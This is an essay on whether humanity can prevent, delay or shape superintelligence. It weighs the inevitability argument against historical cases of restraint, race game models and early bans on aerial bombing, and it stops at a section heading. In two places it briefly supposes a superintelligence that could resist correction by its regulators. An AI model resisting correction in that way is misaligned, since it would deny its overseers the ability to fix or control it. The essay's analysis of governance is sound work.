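# Can humanity steer the development of superintelligence? The inevitability argument, past technologies and the influence of public opinion

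## What it would mean to steer a technology

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one yet, but several companies are trying, and people disagree about whether the rest of the world could stop them, slow them down or change what they make. Some hold the inevitability claim, the view that a technology will arrive whatever people collectively choose. In its general form, this view is called technological determinism. Its supporters point to aircraft and DNA technology, which spread despite alarm and attempts at control. Others answer that societies have often delayed, changed or rejected valuable technologies and could do so again. The debate is older than AI, and many of the arguments people now make about AI were published decades ago.

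Two of the leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have reported progress on automating AI research, a step towards superintelligence. This step matters because AI might improve very fast if each system helps to build a more capable successor, a loop usually called recursive self-improvement. OpenAI said in its September 2026 post *Research acceleration* that it had developed an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days' length under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In a post the same month on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, under human supervision, as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Both companies assessed their own progress, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

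### Whether, when and in what form

People prevent a technology if their actions stop anyone from ever building it. They delay it if their actions make it arrive later than it otherwise would have. They shape it if they change how it is built or used. Arguments about inevitability often fail to distinguish these. Suppose a ban lasts thirty years and then collapses. The ban failed to prevent the technology, but calling it a failure overlooks the delay. If engineers spent those years making the technology safer, the ban also shaped it.

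Shaping is the easiest of these to overlook. In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) recalled telling engineers and managers that Americans might organise television without nationwide corporate networks. Many of them took this as an attack on technology itself and told him he wanted to send everyone back to the Middle Ages. By then it was too late to prevent television, but people could still choose who owned the networks. The same goes for AI, up to a point. People can argue over who controls a superintelligent system and what safeguards it has, but anyone who thinks its builders could not control it at all will find shaping a poor substitute for prevention.

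Restraint here means a deliberate decision not to develop or use a technology that one could develop or use. Technologies can also go unbuilt for other reasons. By Winner's account, Hero of Alexandria had a small steam engine and a cart that ran on wooden rails, but the engine stayed a toy and the cart was used to wheel gods on to the stage in plays. This was not restraint, because people in antiquity had little use for a railway and never decided against building one.

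### Three strengths of the inevitability claim

People who say a technology "can't be stopped" may mean any of three things, and different evidence would disprove each.

The absolute version of the inevitability argument is that nothing anyone does can change the outcome. To refute this, it is enough to find one technology that people knew how to build and that somebody with money or power wanted, but that went unbuilt for a long time because others decided against it.

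The date-only version holds that choices can change when a technology arrives, but nothing else. The founders of Mechanize, an AI start-up, argued roughly this in a 2025 essay. No finite stretch of history can refute the claim, because its defenders can always reply that the technology just hasn't arrived yet. It is therefore harder to refute than the absolute version, but also less informative. A legislator deciding on a law wants to know whether it would delay the technology by five months or by a century, and a century's delay is close enough to prevention for everyone now alive.

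The conditional version of the inevitability argument holds that choices matter only when all competitors make them. This is hardly determinism, since nobody would build the technology if every competitor stopped. The argument rests on competitive pressure, the loss that a company or state expects if it holds back while rivals go on. If only one company stops, a rival builds the technology anyway. The argument therefore depends on practical matters such as how many competitors there are and whether they can check on one another. Leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to a place or actor that the restriction does not reach, is evidence for this version. A country or company that changed its rivals' behavior by holding back alone would be evidence against it.

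Someone can easily start by asserting the absolute version and, when questioned, defend the conditional one, which is much easier to believe. The difference matters because a treaty is pointless if the absolute version is true, but is the thing to try if only the conditional version is.

### Where the idea comes from

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul, writing in the 1950s, came close to the absolute version of the inevitability argument. He wrote that "technique" had become autonomous, obeyed its own laws and left no room for human autonomy. By "technique" he meant every method, in any field, that people arrive at by reason and value for its efficiency, which covers far more than machines.

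Winner took the phrase "autonomous technology" from Ellul and applied it to every view that technology has slipped out of human control. He found that what Ellul called self-augmentation is a fairly ordinary process, the daily work of thousands of scientists and engineers who can each choose a problem but cannot individually halt the whole. Temptation explains much of the rest. Winner quotes the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who told a security hearing in 1954 that the hydrogen bomb programme of 1949 made so little technical sense that one could argue against wanting the bomb at all. By 1951, Oppenheimer said, the design was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that".

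Winner judged any moratorium on research (a temporary halt, voluntary or legal) "unthinkable at present", and noted that the one molecular biologists had just tried was short-lived. But he denied that outcomes are inevitable "in any absolute sense". Much of his material is testimony from scientists and writers who felt that events had moved beyond their control. Their testimony is good evidence of how they felt, but weak evidence on whether anyone could have stopped those events.

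In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner asked two questions that people tend to merge under the phrase "technological determinism". He asked whether machines determine what sort of society people live in, and whether the machines themselves come in a fixed order. The second question is the one that bears on inevitability. Heilbroner thought that machines do come in a fixed order and that no society can skip a stage: the steam-mill follows the hand-mill, the hydroelectric plant follows the steam-mill, and nuclear power follows electricity.

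Heilbroner called his own evidence suggestive. Several people often make the same discovery or invention independently at about the same time. Technology rarely makes great leaps, and nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500. Scientists can also say roughly what will be possible in twenty-five or fifty years. Heilbroner explained this pattern by arguing that inventors cannot get far ahead of what people in their time know, or go beyond what workshops in their time can make. James Watt and Matthew Boulton, for example, had a sound design for a steam engine but struggled to fit the piston to the cylinder.

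He claimed only a prima facie case for this, and even if it holds, it does not establish inevitability. If the order of steps is fixed, we can infer which step comes next, but not when it will come or that anyone has to take it. Multiple discovery suggests that stopping a single inventor achieves little, because others are close behind. It does not show what would happen if a whole society, or every society, decided against the work.

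Heilbroner also qualified his own argument. The system of interchangeable parts appeared first in France and then independently in England, but failed to take root in either for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in America, where labour was expensive, guild traditions were absent and the government backed it. So where a technology flourishes and how people use it depend partly on policy. Heilbroner treated technological determinism as the problem of one historical period, in which markets and science had set technical change loose while the agencies that might guide it were "still rudimentary". He thought the problem would last until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967. On that account, technological change feels inevitable because institutions are weak, and that feeling could end.

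The most careful modern statement is the technological completion conjecture in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009). Bostrom conjectures that as long as research and development do not "effectively cease", people will sooner or later gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. On this view, funding decisions can change the order in which capabilities arrive, but even a neglected one arrives eventually, either because somebody reaches it by an indirect route or because general progress in instruments and understanding makes the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

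Bostrom names two ways in which the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, even though science continues. The second is prevention, as defined above. Permanently ruling out superintelligence while the rest of science continues would therefore require the conjecture to be false, but delay is compatible with it because Bostrom sets no date. He also points out that obtaining a capability does not settle whether or how people will use it, and that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the laws and institutions around them. His position is the date-only version with supporting reasons, and it leaves people a great deal to decide.

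Timing also makes technologies hard to steer, a problem the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, control is easy, but nobody yet knows the effects well enough to say what needs controlling. Later the effects are plain, but industries, jobs and habits have grown up around the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge did not think this made control hopeless, and he advised people to favour decisions they can easily undo. His dilemma also suggests that delay is most useful when people learn something during it and the technology is not yet entrenched. If a superintelligence could resist correction, people might be unable to control it at all by the late stage.

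### How to tell whether anyone made a difference

When a technology stalls after a law, a protest or a boycott, whether the intervention caused the stall depends on what would have happened without it. The technology might have stalled anyway because it cost too much, did not work or found no buyers. Schedules that engineers drew up before the intervention can help answer this, as can comparisons with other places. If a neighbouring country without the rule also built nothing, the rule probably had little effect. If the neighbour built a lot, the difference between the two countries is a first estimate of the effect, though leakage inflates it, because some of what the neighbour built may have moved there to escape the rule. The effect also depends on multiple discovery, since stopping one team delays the technology by only about six months if a second team is six months behind.

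A measure and its effect may last for different lengths of time. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Such a pause may delay a release by two weeks, or not at all if the engineers make up the time. At the other end of the scale, any claim that a technology has been prevented is provisional, because the most anyone can observe is that nobody has built it in, say, fifty years.

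Cases also differ in how the public acted, if it acted at all. A majority in a poll changes nothing unless it influences someone who can decide. Voters can remove an official or pass a measure. A few dozen determined residents may be enough to get a local board to refuse a permit. Protesters can make a project costly or embarrassing. Employees can refuse the work or leave, which has the most effect where their skills are scarce, and customers can decline to buy. Experts can speak in public, but the effect is hard to judge because they often advise governments in private too, and officials may have acted on that advice instead.

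A good case for public influence therefore needs both public disapproval and a later decision by someone whom public pressure could affect, preferably with some record that the pressure was the reason. It also helps to know the issue's salience, meaning how much it affects what people do, especially how they vote, rather than what they tell pollsters. Large majorities can dislike a technology for years without any politician losing a seat over it.

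### The quarrel over AI as a quarrel over history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that much of the disagreement about AI looks technical but is historical. They ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a range of tasks, will transform society, not whether anyone could stop it. But the inevitability claim rests on the assumptions they uncover.

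Fisher and Severini divide the field into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Strong transformationalists think the change is certain, and weak ones think it is likely. Fisher and Severini argue that anyone taking a position has to answer three questions that no experiment can settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead we can sensibly predict, and whether technical progress will keep accelerating.

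In 1904 the historian Henry Adams extended the rate at which coal output doubled into a general law of acceleration. A few years later he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, argues that each technology levels off in an S-curve, but that one curve follows another, so progress as a whole is exponential. His long-standing critic Theodore Modis thinks that progress as a whole is also an S-curve, and that we are now somewhere in the middle of it. But Modis's method has also produced a poor forecast. In 2005 he expected internet use to settle at about 72%, and in the United States it is now about 92%. More data on computer chips can't settle the disagreement, because the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential.

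Fisher and Severini doubt that surveys of AI experts, which Bostrom used in his later book *Superintelligence* (2014), avoid this problem. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators ran, and people who answer a questionnaire about the arrival of AGI probably already take the idea seriously. The experts' forecasts may simply be the old assumptions expressed as numbers.

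Extending a curve of past progress into the future assumes that nobody will act to change it. Adams's coal figures rose because mine owners kept digging and customers kept buying, and either group could have done otherwise. The curve records the results of those choices, so it cannot show that the growth was unavoidable.

Fisher and Severini end with the effects of believing that AGI is inevitable. The science fiction author and computer scientist Vernor Vinge had argued in 1993 that the advantage of building superintelligent machines first would be so great that people would stop at nothing to get it. Fisher and Severini accept that this pressure is real among those who think AGI is coming, but argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. They do not measure this effect. Profit and military advantage might drive the same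 race among people who had never heard of determinism, and nobody has separated the effect of these motives from that of the belief. But if the belief contributes at all, people who predict that AGI is inevitable are helping to make it so.

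## The argument that superintelligence cannot be stopped, and the replies

The founders of Mechanize have written one of the fullest recent defences of the inevitability claim. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water reaches the valley floor all the same. Their argument has four premises:

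1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, so technologies arrive in a roughly fixed order that nobody designed.
2. It hardly matters who the inventors are. Several people often invent the same thing at about the same time, and societies with no contact have arrived at the same basic technologies.
3. Bans hold only where people have a good substitute, or where the technology would take a long time to pay off. They fail where it offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage.
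4. AI offers that kind of advantage, because a machine can in principle do any task, and a country that refuses AI will soon fall far behind.

They conclude that machines will eventually do virtually every human job, and they think people should be glad of it. Extending the argument to superintelligence takes one more step, since a machine could do every job without greatly outperforming the people who do it now. But if competition pushes companies to build a machine as good as a worker, it should also push them to build a better one. They make the date-only version of the claim, and they have a stake in it, because their company is in the business of automating work and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

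Shorter versions of the argument are common in Silicon Valley. Over dinner in 2019, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, paraphrased Oppenheimer as saying that "technology happens because it is possible", according to a profile of Altman carried by the NZ Herald. The remark is false if read literally. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives the example of a machine that spreads caviar on roads, which engineers could build but nobody wants. Altman presumably meant technologies that are possible and that somebody badly wants, a position close to that of Barnett and colleagues.

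The journalist Garrison Lovely attacked this way of thinking in a July 2025 Guardian essay, excerpted on his site, Obsolete. He describes effective accelerationism, a movement whose supporters argue from the second law of thermodynamics that AGI is inevitable. That law also held in 1500, when nobody was building AI, so it can't explain why anyone has to build it now. Lovely replies that technology comes from deliberate human choices and that people have shaped the forces behind those choices before. His reply is too general to refute the inevitability argument, so deciding between them requires specific cases.

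### What multiple discovery shows

Barnett and colleagues give three examples of multiple discovery. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium, by passing a current through aluminium oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who thought this pattern was normal and that discoveries made only once were the ones "requiring special explanation".

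The examples show that the world could have managed without Hall, because Héroult developed the same process in the same year. But nobody was trying to stop either man, so the examples don't show how a law or a boycott would have affected the process. Merton also qualified his claim by calling multiple discovery the dominant pattern "in principle", and nobody can count the discoveries that other people would have made a year later if they hadn't heard the news first.

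When two people who have never met make the same discovery in the same year, the likely reason is that they shared the conditions that made it possible and worth doing. Hall and Héroult both needed a lot of electricity, which generators had only recently made affordable, and both could expect to profit from aluminium, which was then expensive. Anyone able to change those conditions would have affected both men, so multiple discovery is, if anything, evidence of how much inventors depend on their circumstances.

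For AI, the shared condition is computing power. Barnett and colleagues estimate from the revenue of the chip designer Nvidia that nobody could have trained a model as capable as GPT-4 until about 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who wrote his thesis on technological determinism and now works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in February 2025 that the main insights behind neural networks had little effect for a long time because computing was too expensive. He said the insights could not have come much later than they did, because once computing is cheap, any PhD student can experiment and somebody will find them.

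Both sides can cite the cost of computing power. While the computing power needed to build superintelligence is scarce and expensive, a few chipmakers and governments may be able to limit development by controlling the supply, but they can't once students can afford it.

The argument from isolated societies is weaker. Barnett and colleagues note that when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been separated from Europe for more than 10,000 years and still had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials, much as the Spanish did. They also list the wheel among the technologies that separate civilisations developed independently. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago objects that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but never on carts, although the Maya built raised roads, one of them over sixty miles long. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals,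 but Drago replies that wheelbarrows can be pushed without animals.

He adds that the Greeks built a mechanical astronomical computer in the second century BC, and that nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. The Romans had a concrete so durable that engineers have only just learned how to reproduce it. (Drago has a commercial interest too, as the co-founder of an AI company, Workshop Labs.)

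These cases count against the view that a technology appears soon after it becomes possible. They give less support to the idea that people can steer a technology, because as far as anybody knows, the Aztecs never considered the cart and rejected it, and the ancients never rejected Hero's steam engine. A defender of inevitability can also point out that cars are now common in Mexico City. Drago calls that reply unfalsifiable, which is the usual weakness of the date-only version, and anyone who gives it concedes a delay of many centuries.

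Penicillin is a more recent example of a slow start. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but according to Grace, nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. The delay happened because few people saw how valuable penicillin could be, not because anyone was holding it back. Grace takes this as evidence that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people assume. That was true in 1930, but thousands of well-paid people are now looking for the next advance in AI, so penicillin's eleven-year delay is a poor guide to how long a similar gap would last today.

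### How competition spreads a technology nobody chose

While multiple discovery concerns how a technology appears, Dafoe's work on how technologies spread better explains why people might end up with a technology that few of them wanted. At first, most groups can ignore a new technology. Then one group adopts it and becomes richer or better armed, and the others have to copy that group or lose land, trade or people to it. After enough rounds, everybody has the technology. This explanation doesn't require technology to have a will of its own, as it seemed to have in Ellul's account. Historians had objected that technology only opens a door and forces nobody through it. Dafoe replied that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

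Actual wars are rare, so a historian who studies one factory or one laboratory may never see this pressure. Dafoe thinks it acts mostly before any attack, when people adopt the technology because they fear falling behind.

Dafoe's main case is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for 200 to 250 years, took over a country with plenty of firearms. By his account, they gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the Japanese had forgotten how. Then in 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, showed what his cannon could do to the shore, and promised to return the next year with more ships. Within about fifteen years the Tokugawa regime had fallen, and Japan was sending people abroad to collect books on Western industry.

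Japan kept up its restraint for about two centuries, but it had the sea for protection, and the restraint lasted only as long as stronger countries stayed away. The case is strong evidence for the conditional version of the inevitability claim but poor evidence for anything stronger, because Perry came from a country that had never agreed to give up guns. If every country had agreed, there would have been no outsider to force Japan open, unless some country had armed itself in secret.

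The pressure also varies in strength. Dafoe said that military competition has declined greatly in modern times, though a claim that a country is losing ground to an adversary can still sway its government. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt new technology to avoid attack or coercion, and that leaders are more willing to speed up adoption when states compete more intensely. If they are right, better relations between the great powers would by themselves weaken the push to build superintelligence.

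### A worked example with independent developers

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why people find the argument from competition so convincing, and what that argument assumes. Suppose five companies are working independently to build a superintelligence, and each succeeds at a rate of 10% a year. The combined rate is 50% a year, so the average wait for the first success is 1 ÷ 0.5, or two years. If three companies stop, the combined rate falls to 20% and the average wait rises to five years.

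Each company that stops adds more to the average wait than the one before it. When the first of the five stops, the wait rises from two years to two and a half. When the fourth stops, it rises from five years to ten, and when the last one stops, the wait never ends. The first company to stop would therefore give up its own chance of building superintelligence to delay it by an average of only six months. This competitive pressure explains how every company can want a slower race while none slows down.

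A similar calculation applies to countries or companies deciding whether to build superintelligence at all. Suppose there are ten of them and each has a 90% chance of abstaining. The chance that all ten abstain is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%. If they have to decide again every year with the same odds, the chance that all ten abstain for a decade is roughly 1 in 38,000, so at least one would almost certainly go ahead even though each is likely to abstain in any given year.

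These results assume that the ten decide independently. Suppose instead that they all need chips from the same supplier, or are all subject to the same rule, and there is a 90% chance that the supplier refuses or the rule holds, in which case nobody can build. Each of the ten still has a 90% chance of not building, but the chance that somebody goes ahead drops from 65% to 10%. Similarly, a supplier that cuts off all five companies lowers all five rates at once, which can lengthen the wait by far more than six months.

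Real developers partly depend on one another, and some of these links make restraint harder. If three of the five companies close and half of their capacity moves to the other two (known as leakage), the combined rate is 35%, rather than the 20% it would be if no capacity moved, and the average wait is just under three years instead of five. Other links make restraint more effective. Companies that are behind learn from what the leaders publish, so a leader that publishes less slows down the rest as well. Grace lists publishing less among the things an AI company could do.

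Grace also argues that people can hold back together without a treaty. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost nobody would benefit from it. Hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, even people who think those clothes look better, because it would be odd. Countries with very different cultures have ended up with similar restrictions on several risky technologies without a central body telling them to. Public opinion could have the same effect on AI if alarm spread across borders and pushed many developers in the same direction at once. Grace's examples show that shared restraint is common, but they involve little or no temptation to cheat, whereas a developer that cheated on AI might expect to make a fortune.

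Beliefs can also coordinate developers in the wrong direction, as in the self-fulfilling race that Fisher and Severini describe. Grace quotes a British national survey whose respondents felt they had no control over AI's development. Some blamed the power of companies or governments, and others expressed versions of technological determinism. The essay Keep the Future Human calls the supposed inevitability of superintelligence "a choice masquerading as fate" and argues for global limits on how capable AI may become.

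Drago makes a related accusation against Mechanize. He argues that the company needs scarce engineers, so it needs them to believe that their refusal would change nothing. He also says that people who truly thought an outcome inevitable would not bother to work for it. This second claim is unfair to Barnett and colleagues, who openly want to hasten the outcome and could do so even if it were certain. But Drago's point about scarcity is a good one, because if hiring these engineers can bring the date forward, enough of them refusing together can delay it.

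The hardest objection to a common rule is that the number of possible developers grows. In a passage that Grace quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on the dangers of AI, argues that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He thinks that if all the powerful actors held back, they would only delay the danger, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere. In the example, the rule has to bind ten developers this year and perhaps fifty a few years later, some of them small enough to escape notice.

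Grace replies that delay is worthwhile because each year gives researchers more time to work on safety and governments another chance to reach an agreement. Public opinion can shift fast, as it did in February 2020 when people realised that Covid was coming. She also suspects that when regulation or public distaste slows a technology, the delay is often much longer than a year or two.

### Which bans have held

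Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that some technologies look like exceptions. They say that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job. They also say that human cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation. They contrast these cases with three restrictions that failed. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing presses in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, but Protestantism spread anyway. Britain made it illegal to export industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but gave up within five years as the software spread over the internet.

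Each of these governments wanted to control what other people did with a technology it valued, rather than give it up, and each lost control through leakage. The Catholic monarchs wanted presses that printed what they approved of. Britain was using the machines itself and wanted to keep them from its competitors, and the American government promoted encryption to which it would hold a key. These cases are a fair warning to any government that hopes to have superintelligence to itself, but they hardly bear on whether governments that all feared the same technology could leave it alone. Nuclear weapons, which Barnett and colleagues also cite, are a harder test.

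Grace has her own list of technologies that she guesses are valuable and that people have drastically slowed out of concern for safety or ethics. It includes nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering, several kinds of weapon and the genetic modification of humans. In her most striking example, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

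Grace put the list together quickly, with some help from a spreadsheet in Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* and from GPT-3, an early language model, and it is uneven. It includes fracking, for example, even though fracking has transformed American energy. The strep vaccine is better evidence, because a regulator held up a possible protection against a deadly disease for about thirty years. That counts against a prediction by Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, that regulation to slow AI would fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. Barnett and colleagues could answer that doctors had antibiotics as a substitute, and that no country was going to lose a war for lack of a strep vaccine. Both answers are fair, and Grace's other examples are open to similar ones. The list refutes the idea that anything valuable gets built promptly, but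 it is weaker evidence against the narrower claim about quick and overwhelming advantages.

The historical record also makes restraint look rarer than it is. Technologies that were built leave patents, companies and museum pieces, while those that people decided against leave at most some minutes in an archive, so anyone trying to recall examples will think mostly of what was built. This is the reason for systematic searches such as Maas's, or the project on "resisted technological temptations" at AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay. But a researcher looking for restraint can just as easily overcount it by including ideas that were abandoned because they were no good. A case should count only if the technology would probably have worked, somebody wanted it, and someone with the power to stop it decided to.

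If bans hold where there are substitutes, creating a substitute is one way to make a ban possible. Drago's example is renewable energy, which for a long time could not compete with fossil fuels. Governments subsidised it and investors kept it going until it could. He would like the same done for AI that helps a person do a task instead of replacing the person. The general strategy, called differential technological development, is to speed up safer technologies relative to riskier ones. Dafoe's favourite example is the seatbelt, which somebody could have invented before the car.

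Dafoe thinks the idea is important but doubts how often it can work. Someone has to spot two workable paths before others have taken either, when the market pays well for finding even one, and then predict where each leads. Barnett and colleagues object more specifically that an AI that needs a person beside it will lose to one that doesn't wherever the person's time is the main cost. For example, a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a manufacturer can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. Grace is more hopeful about particular benefits. She thinks that AI systems limited to medicine, for instance, might deliver a good part of what people want from superintelligence. If so, the substitute would need to match superintelligence only at the things people would miss most.

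### Whether anyone can recognise an overwhelming advantage in advance

The claim that bans fail against a "quick, overwhelming" advantage is useful only if we can tell beforehand which technologies offer one. Drago accuses Barnett and colleagues of reasoning backwards, by inferring that a technology was decisive because people built it early, or that it didn't matter much because they could have built it and did not. One can avoid this circularity by first setting the criteria: how good the substitutes are, how soon the gain would arrive, and whether it would go to whoever built the technology. Barnett and colleagues supply some of these criteria, but they apply them to cases whose outcomes they already know.

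People are not very good at judging a technology's value in advance. Few saw what penicillin was worth in 1928. Drago says that most people at OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to succeed, and that Google gave away the transformer, the design behind modern language models, by publishing it. These were experts judging their own products. Developers act on the advantage they expect, which can be far larger or smaller than the real one. New evidence or a good argument can also change what they expect.

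The expected advantage of AI is plainly large today, but it is less clear that a superintelligence would benefit whoever built it. Grace's strongest argument is that a machine that ruins its maker is worth no more to the maker than the caviar spreader. Somebody might build one by mistake, but they would have no economic incentive to do so. She illustrates this with simple games. In the usual arms race, two players each decide whether to build weapons at a cost of 1, and a player who ends up with more weapons takes everything the other owns, worth 10. Grace then supposes that if either player builds, both lose everything, with certainty in one version and with a probability of 50% in another. The table shows one player's expected gain or loss.

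| What happens | Arms race | Certain ruin | 50% chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player builds alone | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

In the arms race, a player does better by building, whatever the rival does. If building is certain to cause ruin, it is always a mistake. If the chance of ruin is 50%, the best choice is to match the rival, so both can safely hold back as long as each trusts the other to do the same.

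With the same payoffs, the game is an ordinary arms race if the chance of ruin is below 45%, and nobody should build if it is above 90%. The machine-learning researchers in the survey Grace cites gave a median of 5–10% for AI destroying humanity, which seems to count against her case. But her payoffs, which she says are made up, treat extinction as no worse than losing everything to a rival. If extinction is ten times worse, a player should not build alone once the risk passes about 8%. The 90% threshold stays the same, assuming a second builder adds no risk, because a player whose rival is building faces the danger either way.

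Across that wide middle range, someone who takes extinction seriously should hold back if the rival holds back and race if the rival races. The two sides can end up in a race that neither wants, or both can hold back because neither has reason to start, depending on what each believes about the other. Inspections and treaties are useful because they can change those beliefs.

Grace also built a more detailed model, in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one scenario, the rival puts everything into speed, and half of one side's safety work carries over to the other. Unsafe AGI has a 7% chance of killing everyone and a further 7% chance of locking in mediocre values. The cautious side then does best by putting everything into safety, even though it gives up any chance of finishing first, because getting the rival's system halfway to full safety is worth more than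 an even chance of winning with an unsafe one. Grace says her models probably aren't very good. This result would also disappear if the rival ignored the safety work. Still, it shows that a rival's racing is not always a sufficient reason to race.

### The view that ordinary regulation is enough

Some people think that both sides are worrying about the wrong thing. They see AI as a powerful but familiar kind of technology, which governments can regulate as they did aviation and recombinant DNA, both once feared and now used every day. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, comes close to this position when it complains that the public debate sets machines against humans, with prophets on either side. On this view, AI is already widely used, and its significance will depend on the uses people design.

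One way to reach this position is to deny that superintelligence is coming at all. Campanella (2024) sympathetically describes Erik Larson's argument that it is a mistake to reduce human intelligence to calculation and problem-solving, and that people know too little about their own mental processes to reproduce them in a machine. If he is right, nobody needs to stop superintelligence. But this report defines superintelligence by how well a system performs, not by how it works, and aircraft fly without flapping their wings. Larson would have to show that some cognitive tasks are beyond any machine that does not think as people do. OpenAI's own account of its research intern makes such a limit harder to believe.

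A more cautious supporter of ordinary regulation can accept that superintelligence is possible and still expect testing, licensing and liability to keep it in check. This view assumes that people can shape how superintelligence develops, so it contradicts the absolute version of the inevitability argument as much as a call for a ban does. It also requires much less international coordination than a ban, since each country can begin with its own rules, although a country with strict rules may lose business to one with lax rules.

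The main difficulty is that regulators learn from accidents. After an air crash, investigators find the cause, the rules change, and other people keep flying. This works because a crash leaves the regulator and nearly all the public alive and able to act. It could work for AI too, if the first serious failures are small and people recognise them as failures. But if a superintelligence could resist correction, regulators might not get a second attempt. People who trust ordinary regulation expect usable warnings, while those who want to stop superintelligence fear that the first clear warning will come too late.

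## Aviation: a technology that spread despite attempts to limit it

Aircraft are a natural example for anyone who thinks technology can't be stopped. Orville and Wilbur Wright made the first controlled, powered flights on 17 December 1903 in North Carolina. Nine days earlier, a machine Samuel Langley had built with US Army money had fallen into the Potomac River on launch. Alberto Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian, flew in Paris in 1906. Louis Blériot crossed the English Channel in 1909, Italian airmen dropped bombs on Libya in 1911, and by 1914 every great power had military aircraft.

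The Wrights also unintentionally showed what happens when the leader stops. They did not fly between October 1905 and May 1908 because they feared that rivals would copy their machine before they could sell it. By then they had already flown 24 miles in a single flight, while the best European flight by January 1908 was a one-kilometre circuit by Henri Farman. The Europeans narrowed the gap during the pause but did not close it, so without the Wrights a practical aeroplane would probably have arrived some years later, but not decades later. This fits the pattern of multiple discovery, although the Europeans were not fully independent, since they had read descriptions of the Wrights' gliders.

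As with aluminium and the telephone, nobody tried to stop the invention of aircraft, but governments did try to control their use in war.

### Early bans on bombing

Attempts to limit aviation began before there were any aeroplanes. On 29 July 1899, delegates to a peace conference at The Hague agreed to ban the dropping of explosives from balloons, or by "other new methods of a similar nature", for five years. The text, which the International Committee of the Red Cross publishes as *Declaration (IV,1)*, bound the parties only in wars among themselves. They gave up little by agreeing to it, because no army yet had a balloon it could steer over a target. The American delegate William Crozier had asked for the five-year limit in case a more accurate flying machine turned out to shorten wars.

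France, Austria-Hungary, Belgium and several other countries ratified the agreement in September 1900, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database. China ratified it in November 1904, less than ten months before it expired.

The great powers had accepted the ban before they had the weapon. When governments met again in 1907, aircraft were starting to look useful, and most of those powers dropped the ban. The conference renewed it until the end of a third peace conference, which never took place. Britain and the United States signed, and Britain ratified in November 1909, as the UK Treaty Series records in its *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1910). France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not join. Others, including Argentina, Austria-Hungary and Bulgaria, signed but have no ratification in the Treaty Database.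 The ban also lapsed in any war that a non-party joined, so it did not apply in the First World War, and the German crews who bombed London from airships in 1915 did not violate it.

After the war, the victors used the Treaty of Versailles (1919) to deny a single country, Germany, any military or naval air force. In a clear case of leakage, German officers moved the forbidden work abroad, out of the inspectors' reach. From the mid-1920s they ran a secret flying school at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, and the manufacturer Junkers built aircraft near Moscow. At home, gliding clubs and a subsidised airline maintained a supply of trained pilots without breaking the treaty. Hitler's government announced its new air force in March 1935. The treaty had delayed an open German air force by about sixteen years, but it hadn't preserved the victors' lead or Germany's consent to the ban. The unequal treatment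 became a grievance that German diplomats took to the next round of talks.

### The Geneva plans

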